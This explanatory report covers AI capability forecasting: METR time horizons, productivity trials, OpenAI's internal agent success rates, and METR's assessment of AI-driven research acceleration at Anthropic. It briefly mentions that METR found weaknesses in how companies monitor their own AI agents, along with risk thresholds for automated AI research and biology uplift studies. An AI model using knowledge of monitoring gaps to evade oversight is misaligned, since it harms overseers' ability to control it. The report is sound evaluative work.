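The forecaster can then estimate the current value before predicting later ones. She multiplies the old value by the likely growth since the test and considers whether developers have announced stronger models that nobody has measured yet. In April 2026, someone who did this for METR's 80% horizon would have started the forecast above 1.5 hours, though probably below 3.1.

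Little direct evidence shows that using newer evidence makes forecasts more accurate. The closest thing to a test is AI Digest's FrontierMath question. People who answered it after o3's announcement had a smaller median error than those who answered before, but in the opposite direction. However, the two groups were made up of different people, and this was only one question.

Even forecasts made from current evidence need updating. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" to mid-2028, from the late 2029 date he had published three months before. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work. His reasons included METR's switch to its new tasks as well as results from newer models, so part of the change came from a different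 test rather than from faster progress. The revision shows how quickly a published forecast can stop representing its author's view, but not that the newer date is more accurate. The group tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter.

Broader forecasts seem to change more slowly. In 2025 and in spring 2026, LEAP asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. A reader could use the older survey for this question without being badly misled, but the second survey's time-horizon forecasts were out of date before it closed.

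Forecasters sometimes expect less from AI after seeing new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of epidemic risk after seeing the results of a laboratory trial with AI assistance. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. They may all have learned something, or they may have come to share the same mistake by reading each other's forecasts.

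### Reading too much into a new result

A forecaster who watches for new results can make the opposite mistake of treating a single result as a new trend. The best published 80% horizon rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.1 hours on 8 May. If that pace continued, the horizon would double every 17 days and reach about 44,000 hours by the end of the year, or some 22 years of full-time work. This projection is far too high because it treats the gap between an old record and a new publication as the time the progress took.

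How far a new result should change an estimate depends on how precise it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the past trend predicts a horizon of 8 hours for a new model, with a standard error of half a doubling. A test then gives 16 hours, with a standard error of one doubling. If the two errors are independent, the weight on the new result is

$$w = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2$$

The forecaster should move a fifth of the way from the trend to the new result, measured in doublings. Her estimate becomes $8 \times 2^{0.2}$, or about 9.2 hours. If a second, equally imprecise result is also one doubling above the trend, their combined weight rises to a third, and she should expect horizons about 26% above the trend instead of 15%. Two results from the same set of tasks would justify a smaller change because they share some of their errors.

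*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, follows similar reasoning. It explains why its author came to expect faster progress in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he considered this only a small reason to change them, since some models are bound to be larger improvements than others. When Opus 4.6 also exceeded his expectations, he gave that more weight.

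A few months earlier, the same blog had revised its forecast in the other direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of very early automation of AI research, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Both changes may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a reader who found only the earlier post in 2026 would have seen a slower forecast than Redwood then held.

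## Experiments and workplace data that test what scores were taken to predict

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about how much useful work AI will do. At work, people have to explain each task to the AI, then check and fix the result, and no benchmark score includes that time. Some researchers measure its effect by randomly assigning who may use AI. Others count finished products, and AI companies record how often AI succeeds at the tasks their employees give it.

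### Experienced developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers who had moderate experience of AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly where it helps most, which would have made it look more useful than it is. When AI was allowed, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

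| Who made the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured in the trial | 19% longer |

A task that takes two hours without AI would take 91 minutes with it according to the developers' forecast, but 143 minutes according to the measured effect. Even after finishing the study, the developers believed that AI had saved them time, so surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them need an independent check.

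The slowdown doesn't contradict the benchmark scores of the time. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of about an hour, though Kwa and colleagues measured task lengths with people who knew the field but not the particular task. The developers in the trial knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. Developers new to a project might have saved time with the same tools. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards.

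By early 2026 the result no longer described current tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that newer models probably speed developers up materially. It also reports that the trial's design has stopped working because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

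Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the study measures a saving of only 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than the one in its raw data, but this conclusion depends partly on judgement about tasks nobody timed.

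Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose a developer runs three agents in parallel on tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and all three finish after three hours. Each task has taken 50% longer, but the developer has finished six hours of work in three. A new trial could avoid this by assigning developers to work with AI in some weeks and without it in others, then comparing how much they finish, though it would still need developers willing to give up AI for a week.

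### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some experts expected a much higher risk of an epidemic once AI could match a top team of virologists on a test. They assumed that a model able to solve laboratory problems on paper would also help people in a real laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. The groups had almost equal experience before the trial, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. For experience in cell culture, a basic technique for growing cells, both averaged 0.4 out of 6.

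The main measure was how many people completed a set of tasks that together represent a virology workflow. In the group with language models, 5.2% succeeded (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of the others (roughly five). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

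The researchers also combined the individual tasks in a secondary analysis that they devised after seeing the data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may instead have reduced the chance of success. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

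Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with language models and 0.167 without. The exception was a long-answer virology test, on which the group with language models scored 0.534 and the group without them scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

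The two studies differ in participants, tasks and setting, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of physical skill. But the contrast may arise because a novice can copy a model's correct answer into a test, whereas in a laboratory she must also carry out each step properly and notice when it has failed. Someone who forecast laboratory success from the computer results alone would probably have expected too much from the models of mid-2025. Relying on the laboratory trial could lead forecasters to expect too little from the models of late 2026, which may be better at diagnosing mistakes from a novice's description or photograph.

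### From code to released software

Studies of software output measure what happens after a task is finished, rather than how long the task takes. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

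Much of that gap could come from work that AI doesn't speed up. If a share $f$ of the work behind a release is coding, and AI makes coding $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A 180% rise corresponds to a coding speedup of $s = 2.8$. If design, review and testing continue at their old pace, coding would have to make up about 36% of the work ($f \approx 0.36$) for releases to rise by 30%. With that share, releases could rise by only about 56% even if coding took no time.

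That calculation equates more coding activity with faster coding, which may be wrong. Programmers may be splitting their work into smaller pieces, or AI may be writing longer code for the same function. Each release might also contain more than before, in which case counting releases would understate the gain. Downloads depend on demand and can take months to rise after a product improves, so they are a poor early measure of productivity.

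The finding matters for forecasts based on code counts, such as Anthropic's eightfold increase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, makes the same point about OpenAI's staff, who were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI calls these numbers hard to interpret because the tasks hardest to automate increasingly limit the pace of research. Its available computing power had also grown, which could account for some of the extra experiments.

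### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI also published a more direct measure, the share of tasks at which its agents succeed. An AI classifier examines work sessions, estimates how long a person would need for each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The rates exclude sessions whose outcome the classifier could not establish. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

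An update on 18 November, the second OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure.

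OpenAI itself cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks and the rest are coding, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

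There are signs of such a shift. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable increases in agent use for monitoring and technical help, and agents succeed at technical questions 72% of the time. But over the same period, researchers began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. The two changes may partly offset each other, and the published averages don't show which was larger. OpenAI could find out by keeping a fixed sample of old tasks and giving it to each new model.

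The rates also leave out work that nobody delegates. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September data. OpenAI said at the time that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, the agents failed most tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true, because a system can sometimes complete a task that takes days and still fail most shorter ones. A forecast should therefore state how reliable the system has to be.

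*OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) describes a survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This is good evidence that researchers value the agents, but METR's trial showed that users can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Spending and running time are also weak measures of output. The agents' daily running time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled between March and October.

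### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate AI's abilities at real work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. Forecasts that convert the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons give roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates.

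Part of the gap arises because the sources time different people. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If METR's reference times exceeded those of OpenAI's researchers by the same factor, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 1.8 and 6.6, and Google's 41-fold gap to between 2.3 and 8.2. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster than METR's reference times and replies that his gaps are larger than that. But a tenfold correction would reduce them to a factor of about three or four.

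The correction may be smaller than this. OpenAI's classifier estimates the time "a human" would take, which could mean an OpenAI researcher or a competent outsider. If it means an outsider, the two scales are closer than the maintainers' example suggests, and more of the gap reflects worse performance on real work.

The choice of 80% success also matters a great deal. A rough check is to fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale):

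| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, which is between METR's long-run pace of seven months and its recent pace of four. At 80%, it barely grows. Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply is about the 80% level.

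The 80% figures in this check are less reliable than the others because they extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours to tasks of about 15 minutes, and two points are too few to show whether the curve has the right shape. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks would give a better estimate. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly a coincidence, because only his figure includes an adjustment.

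Ambiguous tasks have a particularly strong effect on the 80% horizon. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October horizon for the remaining tasks would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. Even then, the benchmark-based forecast would be about 12 times as long, so ambiguity alone can't explain the gap, though ambiguity and differences in reference times together might.

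Other errors make the agents look better than they are. TechRadar reports that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, the true horizon is shorter than any of the estimates. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also inflate the estimates if agents fail more often at work that is hard to check.

Naam has good grounds to warn that a benchmark horizon of 9 hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do a 9-hour task at work. His case that the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons is widening is weaker, since it depends on a few months of data from one company and on which tasks its researchers delegated. Whether the gap is widening matters more for long forecasts. If real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap would be a constant delay of about five doublings,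 or 20 months at the recent rate METR measured and 35 months at the long-run rate. If they grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

Google's data can't settle this, because they cover only one period. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. On 30 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI self-improvement with speeding up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Newer models may have accelerated research in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have meant the parts that AI was already speeding up. Mint cites no measurement for his claim, and he has an interest in making Google's progress look fast. The October assessment is therefore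 better evidence, though it also comes from the company. Anthropic has published less data of this kind, although METR has investigated some of Anthropic's internal records.

### How long the results stay current

The designs that best isolate AI's effect also take the longest, and their results can go out of date before researchers repeat them:

| Design | What it can show | AI it covers |
|---|---|---|
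| METR's developer trial | Whether AI changed the time these developers needed | Tools of February to June 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Whether AI helped novices complete laboratory work | Models of mid-2025 |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang's output study | Whether more coding led to more released software | Tools in use before September 2026 |
| OpenAI's task records | How often agents finished the tasks staff gave them | Agents of March to October 2026 |

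Within about eight months of the trial's end, METR's finding probably no longer applied to new tools. It remains valid for experienced developers using early-2025 tools, and the gap between what those developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. The laboratory trial appeared about six months after its last experiments. OpenAI's November report included data from the previous month, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much faster research became.

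An old trial will usually understate what current tools can do, as long as the tools keep improving. Output studies can also come too early, because firms need time to reorganise their work around faster coding. A forecaster should therefore predict both the test score and how much of the gain will carry over into work. The second prediction needs its own wide interval, and a new trial should change it more than a new benchmark record does.

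## What investigators with inside access found

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster and how much AI contributed to the improvement. METR could see results for models that nobody outside the company could test. Its findings led some forecasters to move their dates forward by a year or more.

### Levels of access

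Anyone can test a released model, so a forecaster can check the developer's published score, choose her own harness and spend more on elicitation. But by the time she gets the model, the developer may already be using a better one.

Early testing shortens that delay. METR's *Updates* lists its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Such tests show what the next public model can do but reveal little about models still in training, and results for one model can't show how fast a company is improving. Testers who have already seen a result also can't fairly enter a contest to forecast it.

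Internal data can show how fast a company's models are improving, because the company measures many of them in the same way. Combined with staff interviews, the data can also help explain that speed, since the company knows how much compute, staff time and AI assistance went into its research. Long access doesn't always help a forecaster, though. METR reports spending three weeks inside Anthropic and another three inside OpenAI testing how well the companies monitor their own AI agents. It found weaknesses in the monitoring but didn't measure how fast capabilities were growing.

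### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers work from 12 August to 29 October. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

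*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

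Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting and analyzing data and commenting on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also made METR partly dependent on data and analysis from the company it was assessing.

### The estimate of 1.9

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, says the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

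To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one break to its scores, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did for the frontier, and divides the slope after the break by the slope before it. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

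The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Both 1.1 and 1.4 lie below the interval, so someone who read only the interval would be too confident that the acceleration was large.

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration since then could be an error. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so including those models could make the measurement less accurate.

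METR's broader judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. METR concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, adds that most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, but the team still disagrees. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on adding compute.

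METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too high because AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also be too low because some growth rates have recently increased further, and because gains on AECI have at times understated the models' real-world effects. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide some of the newest models' progress.

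### What the unreleased models added

Scores for newer, unreleased models raised METR's figure above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in its Haiku 5.5 documentation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

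A rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's uncertainty. The unreleased models matter more because they help distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's progress in two months. It left open whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, which could not be determined from one new model.

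Suppose, with invented figures, that an index normally rises by 1 point a month and a new model scores 6 points above the trend. A model released six months later should score about 6 points above the old trend if the first result was a single jump, but about 12 points above it if the pace had doubled six months before the first model.

Thezvi thinks that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. That may be too strong, because METR's lowest alternative estimate is only 1.1 and the new trend covers a single year. Still, several models above the old trend are stronger evidence of a faster pace than one model would be.

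Forecasters outside Anthropic who chart only public models may therefore underestimate the rate of progress as well as the baseline, if the missing models are the ones that reveal the acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, at a rough guess about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is substantially uncertain about this share and thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

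Ruling out compute still leaves other explanations, such as new training methods that people would have found without AI. METR also couldn't observe Anthropic working without AI during the same months, so it had to judge AI's share from records and interviews.

If $A$ is the total acceleration and a share $s$ of it comes from AI, the pace attributable to AI is

$$A_{\text{AI}} = 1 + s(A-1)$$

times the old one. The table applies this to four of METR's figures. The 50% column is only for comparison, since METR puts the share higher:

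| Total acceleration | If AI accounts for 50% | If AI accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (index with all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's main index estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Uncertainty about the total matters more here than uncertainty about AI's share. With the share fixed at 80%, the result still ranges from 1.24 to 2.6.

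Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than any of these figures suggest. According to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack, according to Infobae. METR treated them as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

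Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast. The unchanged part might include waiting for large training runs to finish.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim could mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post's author considers that very unlikely. Another reason for doubt is that the experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

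Code counts don't settle the question either. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code that productivity had more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate is also of how much more a researcher gets done, which is different from how fast the models improve.

For now, AI seems to work mostly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs that this could change soon.

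### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, thezvi writes. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and could state its main conclusions freely.

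According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would help an outsider check the 80% figure or judge whether the acceleration will last. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled these questions.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

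His safety argument is plausible for details of training methods. It is weaker for results that show only how fast models improve, although a detailed series of such results might also help a competitor guess which methods work. Without seeing the full report, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

Other features of the arrangement call for some caution. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. A second investigation by another organisation would make the estimate easier to trust, though none of this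 shows that it is wrong.

### Anthropic's public and private statements

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

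METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low based only on the evidence in the February report. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so.

In its August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were nearing saturation.

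*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), says the private version was less clear-cut, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators, using the report's numbers. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

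The public statement could be literally true and still mislead a forecaster. "Significantly faster" but less than twice as fast could mean 1.3 or 1.9 times the old pace. If she assumed 1.5 times when the best estimate was 1.97, she would expect a year to bring 1.5 years of progress at the old pace instead of almost two.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors forecast and now works at METR, went further,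 and Thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

So company statements don't always overstate progress. A company has reasons to present its products as powerful, but also to describe risks cautiously when a higher figure could trigger its own safety commitments. There is no evidence that this motivated Anthropic's wording in August. A forecaster should still consider a statement's purpose before deciding whether it is more likely to overstate or understate.

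### How outsiders revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Progress had been slower in reality than in the group's AI 2027 scenario on most measures, but they estimate that the acceleration due to AI was now five months ahead of the scenario.

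The group's main forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, assuming companies don't deliberately slow down much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

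They used several methods, which gave different dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
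| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but the methods aren't independent. Several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so an error in either would affect more than one row.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and think there may be errors in the modelling, though they consider these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They say staff reports may exaggerate the gains. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, its predicted dates moved later. They tried to work out why their earlier model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

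The size of their revision also depends on how much weight METR's estimate deserves. Suppose a forecaster had expected an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3 and gave a 4% chance to anything above 1.7. She then learns of an estimate of 1.7, with an 80% interval from 1.24 to 2.6. The expected value of 1.3 and the 80% level are invented, while the ends of the interval come from METR's range and its guess of 80% for AI's share. If she works in logarithms and treats both distributions as normal, the new estimate gets a weight of about 0.22, and hers rises only to

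$$1.3 \times \left(\frac{1.7}{1.3}\right)^{0.22} \approx 1.4$$

Moving all the way to 1.7 makes sense only if the new evidence also makes her doubt the model behind her old forecast. That doubt can be reasonable, since an outcome with a probability below 4% suggests that the model may be wrong. But the February 2027 date assumes 1.7 is correct, so it leaves out some of the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

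Thezvi found METR's result unsurprising and pointed out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. By contrast, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His forecast is well below METR's central estimate, but it would be right if the total acceleration were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of it.

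### The year ahead

METR learned more from inside access about the past year than about the next one. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

METR's range for Anthropic's present pace, 1.3 to 3 times its old pace, leads to very different forecasts. Suppose the old pace was 0.689 units a year, the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found for the frontier after April 2024. A year would then add 0.90 units at the low end of the range and 2.07 at the high end. By the paper's conversion, time horizons at the end of the year would differ by a factor of nearly 80. The conversion may not hold for horizons that long, and Anthropic's old pace may have been different.

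The findings also cover only one company. A forecaster can use them to raise her baseline and her estimate of the current pace at Anthropic, but she would be guessing if she assumed the same acceleration at OpenAI or Google. Measuring the pace at those companies would require comparable data on their unreleased models.
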